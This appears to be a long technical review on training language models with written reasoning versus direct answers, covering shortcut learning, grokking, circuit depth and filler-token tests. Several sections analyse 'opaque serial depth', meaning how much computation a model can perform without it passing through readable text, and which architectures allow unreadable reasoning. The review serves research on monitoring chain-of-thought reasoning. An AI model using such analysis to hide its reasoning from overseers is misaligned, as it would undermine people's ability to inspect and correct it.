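Compounding errors explain only part of the decline in accuracy on Atom-Task. If each step had succeeded independently at a constant rate, 99.3 per cent accuracy on three-step problems would have meant about 98 per cent on nine-step problems, but the student trained on three-step chains reached only 79.3 per cent. Its written steps include a list of the operations still to come, and on a nine-step problem this list starts out longer than any in training. Repeated duplication can also produce longer strings. The student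 therefore had to apply familiar operations in text unlike what it was trained on.

### Why students that copy answers learn shortcuts

Training on answers rewards any computation that gives the right result on the training cases. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, training on long problems pushes it towards a computation with fewer sequential steps than the original procedure. Such a computation can depend on what the training data happened to cover. For example, the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to tell whether the number of ones was odd or even depended on the counts of ones in the training data.

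The same networks were much less accurate on sequences longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that later positions were no longer new, helped but didn't fully solve the problem. Transformers also sometimes failed to find a good solution when Liu and colleagues randomly hid some of the correct states during training, whereas a recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every position, stayed accurate.

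An experiment with chains of equations shows how the training data determines which computation a student learns. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model to give only the final answer to problems with up to five steps of addition and subtraction modulo 23. They excluded test problems whose opening calculations also occurred in training, so the model couldn't reuse stored partial results.

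When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved every problem of familiar length, as well as 99 per cent of six-step problems and nearly 90 per cent of seven-step ones. Interventions on its activations indicated that training on answers had taught it to compute each intermediate result internally and in order, a method that carried over to these slightly longer problems.

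With the equations shuffled, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40 per cent, and most of the failures were on problems that subtract a variable. Consider the equations a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3 and c = 4 + b. A model can ignore the variables and combine the numbers with the signs in front of them, as 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second equation is b = 3 − a, the same method gives 6 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 15, but the correct result is −1, or 22 modulo 23, because subtracting a reverses the signs of the 6 and the 2.

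On five-step problems with equations in the order of calculation, the model trained on shuffled equations solved 92 per cent if no equation subtracted a variable, 20 per cent if one did, and 4 per cent, about the same as guessing, if two did. Such subtractions only slightly affected the model with hidden steps, even on seven-step problems, so they do not by themselves explain the first model's errors.

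A correct shortcut exists. The answer is always a sum of the numbers with plus or minus signs, and each sign depends on how many later equations subtract the result so far. The model had learned the sum without the rule for the signs. To apply that rule to shuffled equations, it would first have to work out which equations come later in the calculation.

Lin and colleagues found a similar weakness in large language models from 2024 that were told to answer directly. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 per cent as more equations subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions than on three-step problems with two. This suggests that the models use a shortcut, but the evidence is weaker than in the GPT-2 experiment because nobody outside the companies knows what these models were trained on.

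### Combining two facts and comparing two facts

A student that copies answers sometimes learns a general method only after it has memorised its training data. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues studied it in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024), using two tasks that each require two stored facts. In the composition task, the model links one fact to the next. For example, if Barack's wife is Michelle and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. In the comparison task, the model retrieves the same attribute for two people, such as their ages, and decides which is greater.

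In the composition experiment, an 8-layer transformer trained on 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 invented entities. It also trained on some of the questions that could be formed by combining two facts from a 95 per cent subset, along with their answers. The other 5 per cent of facts appeared in training only as single facts. The model could then be tested on new combinations of facts it had already seen combined, and on combinations of facts it had seen only singly.

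After about 14,000 updates, the model had over 99 per cent accuracy on its training data but at most 9.2 per cent on new combinations of the first kind. With about 50 times as much training, it became almost perfect on them. Its accuracy on the second kind stayed at zero, even after 2 million updates. The same architecture eventually succeeded on both kinds in the comparison task.

This happens because of where the network stores its facts. In composition tasks, layers up to the fifth retrieve the first fact and pass on the name that links the two, here Michelle. The layers above then retrieve the second fact. Since every layer has its own weights, the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they retrieve. Storing a fact there doesn't reduce the training loss if that fact never appears second in a combination. In comparison tasks, the lower layers retrieve both facts side by side, so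 one copy of each is enough, and the network can also compare facts that weren't in the training combinations.

Storage also explains why the network eventually stops memorising. The main experiment had 7.2 training combinations for every fact used in them. Storing the 38,000 facts and all their combinations separately takes about 312,000 entries, while storing the facts twice takes at most 76,000. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours the smaller solution. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio of combinations to facts to 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Changing the size of the dataset while holding the ratio fixed made no qualitative difference.

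*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) summarises earlier work with similar results. In that work, models trained only on the single facts could not combine them without written steps, and models struggled when the two facts came from different paragraphs of the training text.

Writing down the linking name should avoid the storage problem. Once "Michelle" is in the text, the next forward pass can use the lower layers again to retrieve her year of birth. The advantage comes from using the same weights twice, which a model can also do without writing anything. Wang and colleagues found that sharing weights between layers helped models combine facts that had never appeared in combination during training.

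*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) tests a transformer that applies one block of layers repeatedly. In one task, the model decides whether a path connects two points in a network, and a built-in restriction lets information travel only one link per repetition. The model learned from final answers alone and then handled longer paths than those in training, whereas transformers with a fixed number of layers barely did.

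Supervising every repetition worsened results on longer paths in all models with a width of 256 or more, so supervising more steps does not always help. Applying a loss to early repetitions may train the model to answer before the relevant information has arrived, which rewards guessing from other features. In modular counting, by contrast, each written remainder is already the correct result at its point in the chain. Chen's architecture also builds in the one-link-per-step procedure, which an ordinary student would have to discover.

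### Students trained on full reasoning traces

Trace distillation trains a student model on everything a teacher model generates before its answer, often including false starts and checks. DeepSeek used this method to train smaller models on the output of R1, its 671-billion-parameter reasoning model. Lin and colleagues cite that work as evidence that smaller models can acquire such reasoning abilities.

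The choice between traces and answers can matter a great deal even when the student already knows how to reason in writing. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 30,000 examples from MetaMathQA, a collection of mathematical questions with worked solutions, and tested them on the grade-school problems of GSM8K:

| Model | Before training | Trained on worked solutions | Trained on answers |
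|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

Training on answers raised Llama's accuracy slightly but reduced Qwen's by more than two thirds. Qwen could presumably solve many of these problems by writing out the working, and the new training taught it to skip the working. The two datasets are closely related, so the results are not evidence of success on very different mathematics.

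The traces do not have to be perfect. In another test, Liang and colleagues altered half of the training solutions by deleting one step or changing a number in it. Qwen's accuracy fell only from 79.2 to 75.7 per cent. Random errors like these can average out over many examples, but a teacher that makes the same mistake every time would be more likely to pass it on.

A good teacher's traces contain few of the situations that the student's own mistakes create. The student learns how to continue from a correct step, but after making a mistake it has to continue from an incorrect one. The bound has the same limitation because its training examples start from correct intermediate states. It also treats a chain as failed once a step goes wrong, so it doesn't account for recovery.

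On-policy distillation addresses this by training on text that the student writes. The student generates a solution y to a problem x, and the teacher then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. A common form of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\,|\,x,y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

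where π_θ is the student, π_T is the teacher, and y_<t is the text before token t. If the student writes a wrong remainder, the teacher's probabilities show what to do next from there, perhaps going back to correct it. Suppose a student with 1 per cent errors per step learns to catch and repair nine in ten of them. Its accuracy over 25 steps rises from 78 to 97.5 per cent.

Anthony and colleagues used the same idea in Hex, with the search labelling positions from the student's own games. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities and new text from the student throughout training. The teacher must also give good guidance on mistakes that it would rarely make itself.

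Reinforcement learning also trains on the student's own text, but often rewards only a correct final answer. It needs no teacher, and it can favour solutions that no teacher would have written. But a correct answer reached by faulty steps earns the same reward as one reached by sound steps, so the student may learn unreliable steps along with good ones. Liang and colleagues exclude this kind of training from their theory because selecting and rewarding whole solutions changes which steps the student learns from.

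### Whether written reasoning is a mirage

Written steps can also reproduce patterns from training without generalising. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chain of thought does only this. They trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to short strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

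The models got the full chain right every time on combinations from training. When they were trained on three of the four possible combinations of the two operations and tested on the fourth, they succeeded 0.01 per cent of the time. They never succeeded when the test involved an operation that was absent from training.

On the fourth combination, the models always got the intermediate string right and almost always got the final answer wrong. For example, shifting the positions of APPLE twice should give PPLEA and then PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues attribute the errors to the models following the most similar combination from training. In this example, the models would write PPLEA and then rotate its letters, which gives CCYRN.

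The experiments also showed the opposite failure. Models trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other always wrote the wrong intermediate string but the right answer. The order doesn't affect the result, so a model that repeated the routine it had learned would do this. Its written steps would then describe a different calculation from the one requested.

These experiments show that training on steps does not guarantee that a model learns reusable steps. They are weaker evidence that written reasoning can't generalise, because the training data contained only three combinations. In these, a letter rotation always followed a position shift in the first step, so a model could fit the data perfectly by learning "after a shift, rotate". Atom-Task has five operations and many more ways to combine them, and its written steps restate the operations still to come. Students trained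 on it handled new combinations well, even when one operation had never appeared in a longer chain. These students also started from a pre-trained model, so the training data may not fully explain their better results.

Zhao and colleagues report that adding a 0.015 per cent share of the missing kind of problem was generally enough for a model to adapt quickly. This fits the view that the models had most of the necessary parts but lacked the rule for choosing between them. It also means that a test on new combinations is valid only if the training data contains almost none of them. Zhao and colleagues answer doubts about small models by pointing to consistent results across sizes from 62,000 to 14 billion parameters, the largest of them fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch.

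Their theoretical argument is less convincing. They prove the bound

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat R_{\text{train}} + 2B\,\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where Δ measures the difference between the distributions of whole problems in training and testing, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. An upper limit on error can't show that error must be high. For three-step training and nine-step tests, Δ is 1, and the second term is already twice the largest possible loss. The bound then permits any result, including the 79 per cent that the Atom-Task student achieved. Liang and colleagues get a more useful bound by comparing distributions step by step.

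The formula also has no term for the complexity of the network, so it can hold only for a network chosen before anyone draws the training sample. Otherwise it would imply that a lookup table, which has no training error, is nearly perfectly accurate on new cases from the same distribution.

### When each choice wins

Copying steps is the better choice when the same few operations recur in many arrangements and the model will face longer or more unusual problems than it saw in training. Each written step must also include everything needed for the next one. When Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the current input from the written steps of Atom-Task, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85.4 to 67.6 per cent. On three-step chains it fell by only about one point, so a developer who tests only short problems could easily miss this weakness.

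Copying answers is better when new cases closely resemble many training cases and speed matters, or when the network can work on all the parts in parallel, as in comparing two facts. It also keeps errors from accumulating when individual steps are unreliable.

Writing out steps does not reduce how much a model must store when there is no rule to apply. A telephone directory is an example, since a number cannot be worked out from a name. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities*, prove that memorising N arbitrary cases can take on the order of N parameters whether or not a transformer writes a chain of thought. Their result covers networks with limited-precision weights and one-token answers. It concerns storage capacity and does not establish what a network will learn from examples.

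Direct answers can also be more accurate than written reasoning when the reasoning would require a long search through many facts. Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison task in which some values, such as entities' ages, were never given and had to be inferred from comparisons with other entities. After prolonged training on answers alone, a small transformer reached 99.3 per cent accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large model from 2024 that received the facts in its prompt, scored 28.7 per cent when answering directly and 11.3 per cent when writing out its reasoning. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. In 70.7 per cent of its written attempts, Gemini searched for a while and then concluded that the answer was impossible to determine. The small transformer had the advantage of training on these facts, and during that training it had worked out most of the missing values and stored them in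 its weights.

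## How much serial computation one forward pass can hold

A model that answers without written steps can use only its layers to compute the answer. Each layer needs the output of the one before, so the number of layers limits how many dependent operations the model can perform in sequence before it produces a token. If a procedure needs a longer sequence, the model can't be carrying it out in hidden steps. We can conclude this without an experiment, but we have to measure the network's depth and the procedure's length in the same unit.

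### Circuits and what written steps add

Complexity theory measures serial computation by circuit depth. A circuit splits a function into simple operations, called gates, each of which works on the inputs or on the results of earlier gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. With one processor per gate, the running time depends only on the depth, and adding more processors can't shorten it.

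The depth of a task depends on what a single gate can do. Adding 25 numbers is one operation if a gate can have any number of inputs, but it takes five levels if each gate adds two numbers. Theoretical work on transformers often uses threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. Two levels of these gates can determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones. For four bits, the first level has four gates, which test for at least one, two, three and four ones. The second level adds the first and third results, subtracts the other two, and outputs 1 if the total is at least 1. With three ones, the total is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. Longer strings need more gates but still only two levels, so this is a constant-depth threshold circuit.

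A forward pass has a similar shape, because each layer combines contributions from many positions at once and longer inputs don't add layers. Theorists have proved that bounded-depth circuits can compute whatever a transformer computes in one pass. The depth of these circuits either stays fixed or grows as the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions, according to the summary in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026).

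Written steps remove this limit. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma proved in 2024 that a fixed-depth transformer that first writes T tokens can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. The model writes the output of one gate per token. Each forward pass looks up the earlier values it needs in the text and combines them, which takes only a few layers however deep the circuit is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how the number of steps grows with the input length. Logarithmic growth adds little. With linear growth, a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, and with polynomial growth it can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. The linear and polynomial results assume a small change to the way standard layers normalise their inputs.

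The claim that a single pass cannot solve every problem solvable in polynomial time rests on a conjecture. Nobody has proved that constant-depth threshold circuits fail on even one such problem, though most theorists expect them to fail on many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, where actions have uncertain outcomes. Even circuits of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve this problem.

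Firm proofs exist for weaker circuits. A fixed-depth circuit with only AND, OR and NOT gates can't tell whether the number of ones in its input is odd or even unless its number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma place a transformer's single pass in this weaker class if its numerical precision stays fixed as the input grows. With enough precision to hold the total number of ones, a single layer can do the same task. So even where there are proofs, whether a task is impossible or easy in a single pass can depend on an assumption about rounding.

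These results are also asymptotic: they describe behaviour as inputs grow without limit, so they are of little use for predicting what a few dozen layers can do with 25 numbers. A network can follow 25 successive rearrangements of a few objects in five levels by combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, and 131,072 in 17 levels. If a task needs logarithmic depth, a large model may have enough layers for every input that fits in its context.

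### Counting the operations in a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations in actual networks. Each gate in their circuits either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or applies a function to a single number. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Finding that minimum is probably infeasible, but any such circuit gives an upper bound, and the network's own code already describes one.

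What they call opaque serial depth counts only the operations between points where a person could read what the model passes on. The calculation has four stages:

1. Mark the readable points, which in an ordinary language model are the input and output tokens.
2. From each readable point, trace every path backwards until it reaches another readable point.
3. Add up the operations on each path. A function of one number counts as 1, and a sum or maximum over n numbers counts as log₂ n, rounded up, because gates combine numbers in pairs.
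4. Take the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The hidden units apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part | Multiply by weights | Sum | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

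The first hidden layer has nothing to add up, because there is only one input. The total depth is 9.

The same method works for Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight language model from Google with 62 layers. Each layer contributes 165 operations plus twice the logarithm of the number of tokens its attention covers. In 52 of the layers, attention covers only the nearest 1,024 tokens, so each of them contributes 185. The other 10 attend to all T tokens. Looking up the input token takes another 19 operations, and turning the final state into scores for the next token takes 33:

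$$52 \times 185 + 10\,(165 + 2\log_2 T) + 19 + 33 = 11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$$

At the full length of 128,000 tokens, the logarithm rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length adds only 20 to the bound.

Each layer normalises its activations four times, which accounts for 76 of the layer's operations. These normalisations mainly rescale the activations, yet they make up about 40 per cent of the bound over the whole model, so the bound is not a count of reasoning steps.

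Working out such a bound by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published an open-source program that does it in seconds. The program doesn't rearrange operations to save depth, and its figure for Gemma 3 27B is 14,856, which is 27 per cent higher than the bound worked out by hand. They used it to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network for each token, are probably shallower than others. Their example has a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, but it also has 28 layers instead of 48 and was measured on much shorter text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used the same program and reported the opposite order for two Gemma 4 models, with a depth of 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for the ordinary one with 31 billion.

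### Deciding where a hidden path ends

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what passes through a point, or considering what training optimised that point to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the second idea into a rule that a developer can apply before training starts. A point ends a hidden path if it meets these conditions:

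- The model's initial training taught it to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
- Its outputs are still limited to tokens whose meanings came from that training.
- Nobody has changed the model so that it reads those tokens as another kind of data.
- Training doesn't send gradients back through the tokens from later computation.

Under this rule, the tokens in a chain of thought still count even if later reinforcement learning makes them unreadable. Internalisation, in which a model learns to omit its written steps, doesn't change the depth either, because the model still has the same layers. A low figure therefore guarantees that long chains of computation have to pass through the text, but not that anyone can follow it.

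Sheffield and colleagues also allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values. This lets them merge successive operations and run the normalisations alongside other work. Their bound for the version of Gemma 3 with a billion parameters is 1,954, while Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same network. Depth figures are comparable only if the same rules produced them. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and S tokens of text, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

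$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\right)$$

which comes to about 5,300 for Gemma 3 27B.

Among open-weight models that reason in text, they found none with a depth above 17,000. Depth closely follows the number of layers. It has grown slowly over recent years, roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters active for each token. At that rate, a model with 16 times as many active parameters is about twice as deep.

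Two models have an unusually high serial depth for their number of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs an iterative normalisation twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run has a depth of 100, so together they add 12,200. Each normalisation takes in only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can't contain hidden reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their measure. Kimi-K3's extra depth comes from a partly recurrent form of attention, and they consider this a real increase.

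Companies rarely publish the depth of closed models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation graphs of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. Even so, Sheffield and colleagues point out, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

### Recurrent, latent and diffusion models

In a standard transformer, a token's state in one layer can depend on earlier tokens only through their states in the layer below. A path through hidden states must therefore move up a layer each time it moves to a later token, and it ends at the top layer, where the model has to output a token. Other architectures allow longer paths. The table shows how the bounds grow, ignoring constant factors, for L layers, T tokens and width D.

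| Architecture | Longest hidden path | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers and along the text | (L + T) log D |
| Looped transformer | Up through the layers k times per token | kL(log T + log D) |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Up through the layers once for each of K states | KL(log T + log D) |
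| Text diffusion, readable drafts | One revision of the draft | About one forward pass |
| Text diffusion, unreadable drafts | All S revisions | About S forward passes |

The bound for recurrent networks overestimates the depth of some of them. Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, updates a hidden state token by token, but its updates can be grouped like the terms of a sum and computed in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. In Coconut-style latent reasoning, however, each state goes through the whole network before the next one starts, so a thousand states give a thousand times the depth of one pass. Models that keep unreadable memories between conversations have no bound in terms of L, T and D, because each session can build on the hidden results of the last.

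Text diffusion models start from a block of random tokens and repeatedly revise the whole block. In DiffusionGemma, each revision passes on a draft and, for every position, an average of the word embeddings weighted by their current probabilities. Engels and colleagues calculated a depth of 608,016 over 48 revisions if those averages count as unreadable, 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, which would cut the depth to about a third. If the averages count as readable, the depth is 23,571, or 1.1 times that of the Gemma 4 model.

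To decide between the two, Engels and colleagues restricted the averages to a few tokens. Scores on mathematics, coding and science tests didn't change when they kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position, or only those with a probability of at least 3 per cent. The tokens above 3 per cent were mostly guesses at the final word in that position or a nearby one. Engels and colleagues concluded that the averages are largely readable, but acknowledged that the argument isn't conclusive. Sheffield and colleagues still classify DiffusionGemma as having high depth, because their rule excludes continuous states however a particular trained model uses them. A developer choosing an architecture needs a rule like theirs, but someone assessing a finished model can also use the token-restriction test.

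### Why a depth bound excludes so little

These figures are upper bounds, so a procedure is certain not to fit in one forward pass only if its serial chain is longer than the bound. In the circuits of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, updating a running remainder takes two operations, an addition and a reduction modulo 7. The bound for Gemma 3 27B therefore rules out running remainders only for sequences of more than about 5,800 numbers. If each layer can do at most one update, the limit is 62 numbers, but that is an assumption about how networks work and does not follow from the bound.

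Even if a procedure doesn't fit in one forward pass, another method may still give the right answer. For example, adding 5,800 numbers in pairs takes 13 levels, and reducing the total once then gives the remainder. Showing that no method fits would require proving a lower bound on the depth of the task itself, and nobody has proved that any polynomial-time problem needs more than logarithmic depth.

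Lookup needs even less serial work relative to its size. Selecting one of N stored entries takes about log₂ N levels, so Gemma 3 can find a token in its vocabulary of 262,144 in 18 levels. A table with the answer for every sequence of 25 numbers modulo 7 would take only 71, although it has 1.3 × 10^21 entries. The limits on circuit size are meant to exclude such tables, but this one could fit within the 10^26 gates that Sheffield and colleagues allow. Gemma 3 27B cannot hold the table because it has far too few parameters to store that many separate answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that anyone using depth to make practical decisions may want to consider only circuits that experts judge reasonable.

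### What fits and what training finds

Transformers can combine facts in parallel, so the number of reasoning steps they can complete in one forward pass can grow exponentially with the number of layers. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave transformers a shuffled list of facts, each linking one number to another, followed by a starting number. The model had to follow a given number of links from there and name the number it reached. They assumed that a position can collect information from an earlier position when the two share a number. Under their rules, a transformer with L layers can always follow 2^(L−1) − 1 links, and up to (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 if the facts come in a favourable order. For three layers, these limits are 3 and 4.

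Three layers can follow a chain of four links. Suppose the chain is A→B→C→D→E and the question starts from A. The first layer joins the two halves of each fact. In the second layer, the question's position copies B from the first fact, while the position of the third fact, C→D, copies B→C and D→E from the second and fourth. In the third layer, the question's position uses B to locate the merged chain B→C→D→E and copies E from it. But a position can attend only to earlier text, so this works only if the third fact comes after both the second and the fourth, which is true in a third of random orderings.

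Tian and colleagues then trained three-layer models and tested them on links that had not occurred in training. The best models were 99.6 per cent accurate with three links. With four links, accuracy was 46.1 per cent, although the training curves show 35 to 40. It was about 90 per cent on favourable orders, in which the information can reach the last position in time, and about 20 per cent on the others, which averages to 43 per cent if all orders are equally likely. Most of the failures therefore came from the unfavourable orders. Only the 10 per cent of errors on favourable orders are clearly failures to learn something the model could represent.

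Width also mattered. A three-layer model with a width of 128 got 11.9 per cent of three-link problems right, while a four-layer model of the same width came close to 100 per cent. The extra layer let it follow one link at a time instead of merging chains in parallel. The three-layer model may have been too narrow to hold the merged chains, or training may have failed to find a way to store them.

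The modular counters show this gap more clearly, because removing the written steps in stages produced working weights where direct training had not. A model's failure without written steps is therefore weak evidence that the task doesn't fit in one forward pass.

The number of links that Tian and colleagues' method can handle at least doubles with each layer, so ten layers are enough for 511 links if the network is wide enough. They also cite a proof by Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky that the required depth grows as the logarithm of the number of links, but the proof assumes a conjecture about parallel computing and limits on the model's size. Following links is a popular test of multi-step reasoning, but a deep model that passes it may have merged the links instead of following them in order.

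### Choosing an informative task

A model's success without written steps is informative if it rules out an explanation. That depends on whether the steps fit within the network's depth, and on how many resources it takes to merge several steps into one.

An experimenter can vary both with cellular automata. The input is a row of cells, each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed table of eight entries gives each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. After s steps, a cell can depend on 2s + 1 starting cells, so merging the steps into one table by brute force takes 2^(2s+1) entries, which is 2,048 for five steps and over two trillion for 20.

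Some tables allow a shortcut that takes much less computation. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. After 16 steps, it is 1 if exactly one of the two cells 16 places to either side was 1 at the start. Rule 110 has a different table of eight entries, and predicting it far ahead is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. If the usual conjecture is right, no shallow circuit can make that prediction for every starting row.

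For Gemma 3 27B, 20 steps fit easily into 62 layers. At 10,000 steps, going through every row in order is impossible, because each step depends on three cells and so needs at least two gates in sequence, or 20,000 in all, against a bound of 11,662. Correct answers on new rows would then support these conclusions:

| | 20 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 90, cheap merging known | Hidden steps or a shortcut | A shortcut |
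| Rule 110, no cheap merging known | Probably hidden steps | An unknown shortcut, or computation outside the single pass |

The conclusions hold only if the answer is a single token, because each additional token requires another forward pass. The row should also be long enough that the possible inputs far outnumber those whose answers the model could have memorized, and the tested cell should not be predictable from a few starting cells. Predictability should be checked on the actual test rows, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy on typical inputs.

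For the 20-step version, the experimenter should first confirm that the model gets the answer right when it writes out every row. Otherwise, a failure to answer directly may only mean that the model never learned the rule.

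## Testing a model by varying how long it may think

A well-chosen task limits which methods could have produced an answer. An experimenter can narrow them down further by keeping the task fixed and changing how much computation the model can do before it answers. This doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it also works on closed models. The model gets the same problems under four conditions:

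1. **Full reasoning.** The model writes out its steps, then answers.
2. **Immediate answer.** The model answers straight after the question.
3. **Filler.** Filler tokens, which are text without relevant content, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, stand between the question and the answer.
4. **Repetition.** The prompt states the problem two or more times before the answer.

In the last three conditions, the experimenter must keep the model from writing out intermediate steps. Experimenters often do this by writing the start of the model's reply, ending in "Answer:", so that the next token has to begin the answer. The filler should be identical for every problem so that it can't contain a hint about any particular one.

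Repeating a problem differs from adding filler because a language model processes text from left to right. It processes the early parts of the first copy before it reaches the question, but at every word of the second copy it can use the whole problem.

### What each explanation predicts

The comparison is most useful when the experimenter sorts the problems by difficulty, ideally by how many steps depend on earlier ones. The explanations then predict different patterns:

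| Source of the fast answer | Immediate answers | Effect of filler or repetition | Effect of full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Right on familiar problems, however many steps they have | Little | Little on familiar problems |
| Parallel shortcut | Worse as the amount of work grows | Can help by spreading the work over more positions | Helps where the shortcut fails |
| Hidden steps | Worse as the chain of steps gets longer | Can help if the chain already fits in the layers | Helps most on long chains |
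| No internal method | Near guessing | None | Large, if the model knows the procedure |

Varying how long a model may think should give similar results whether the model uses parallel shortcuts or hidden steps, especially since harder problems usually require both more work and longer chains of steps. The test is better at detecting lookup, or the lack of any internal method, than at distinguishing parallel shortcuts from hidden steps.

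### Why filler adds room but little depth

Each filler token gives the model another position to compute in, and later positions can use the result. But filler adds very little serial depth, because the experimenter chooses the tokens in advance, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written step does. Better performance with filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model is reasoning in hidden steps.

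*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) introduces a task that needs room for intermediate results. The model receives a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, modulo 10. Among 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10. The number of possible triples grows as the cube of the list's length, while a layer of attention compares only pairs. Each filler dot can hold the sum of one pair, such as 10 + 73 → 83. The next layer can then look for a string that cancels that sum, here 27, so the computation takes many positions but few layers.

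With 12 strings, a four-layer transformer reached 100 per cent accuracy with filler and 66 per cent, near chance, without it. To use the filler, it needed special training in which half of the examples wrote out the pair sums in a fixed order. These examples showed the network a method that it could then carry out with dots in place of the written sums. Networks that Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone did no better than networks without filler. In eight of nine runs, networks also failed to learn to use filler from more natural working, in which each step depends on the previous step's result.

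They give two reasons for this. A dot contains no information about what the network should compute at that position, so it provides little training signal. Ordinary written reasoning is also sequential and seldom demonstrates a method that could run at all the dots in parallel. This fits the results for commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, which did not benefit from filler.

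In their second task, a code at the end of the input determines how to decode all the earlier numbers, so the model cannot decode them as it reads. Repeating the input after the code raised accuracy from 78.7 to 93.6 per cent, close to the 95.1 per cent achieved with written steps.

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that filler can be a very poor substitute for written steps in idealised transformers, where each attention head reads a single position. These transformers need only about one written step per bit to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, but the number of filler dots they need grows faster than any polynomial in the string's length. The result depends on the idealisation, because a single layer whose attention averages over many positions can do the task without any dots.

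### Gains in recent models

Recent models benefit from filler without any known training for it. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that filler or repetition raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on easy competition problems from 45 to 51 per cent. When it answered immediately, the model solved 50 per cent of the problems that he estimated would take a person 3.5 minutes.

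Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on randomly generated problems. One task combined five to seven nested arithmetic operations, and another multiplied two four-digit numbers. Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and the filler was the numbers from 1 to 100. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models:

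| Model | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, immediate | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
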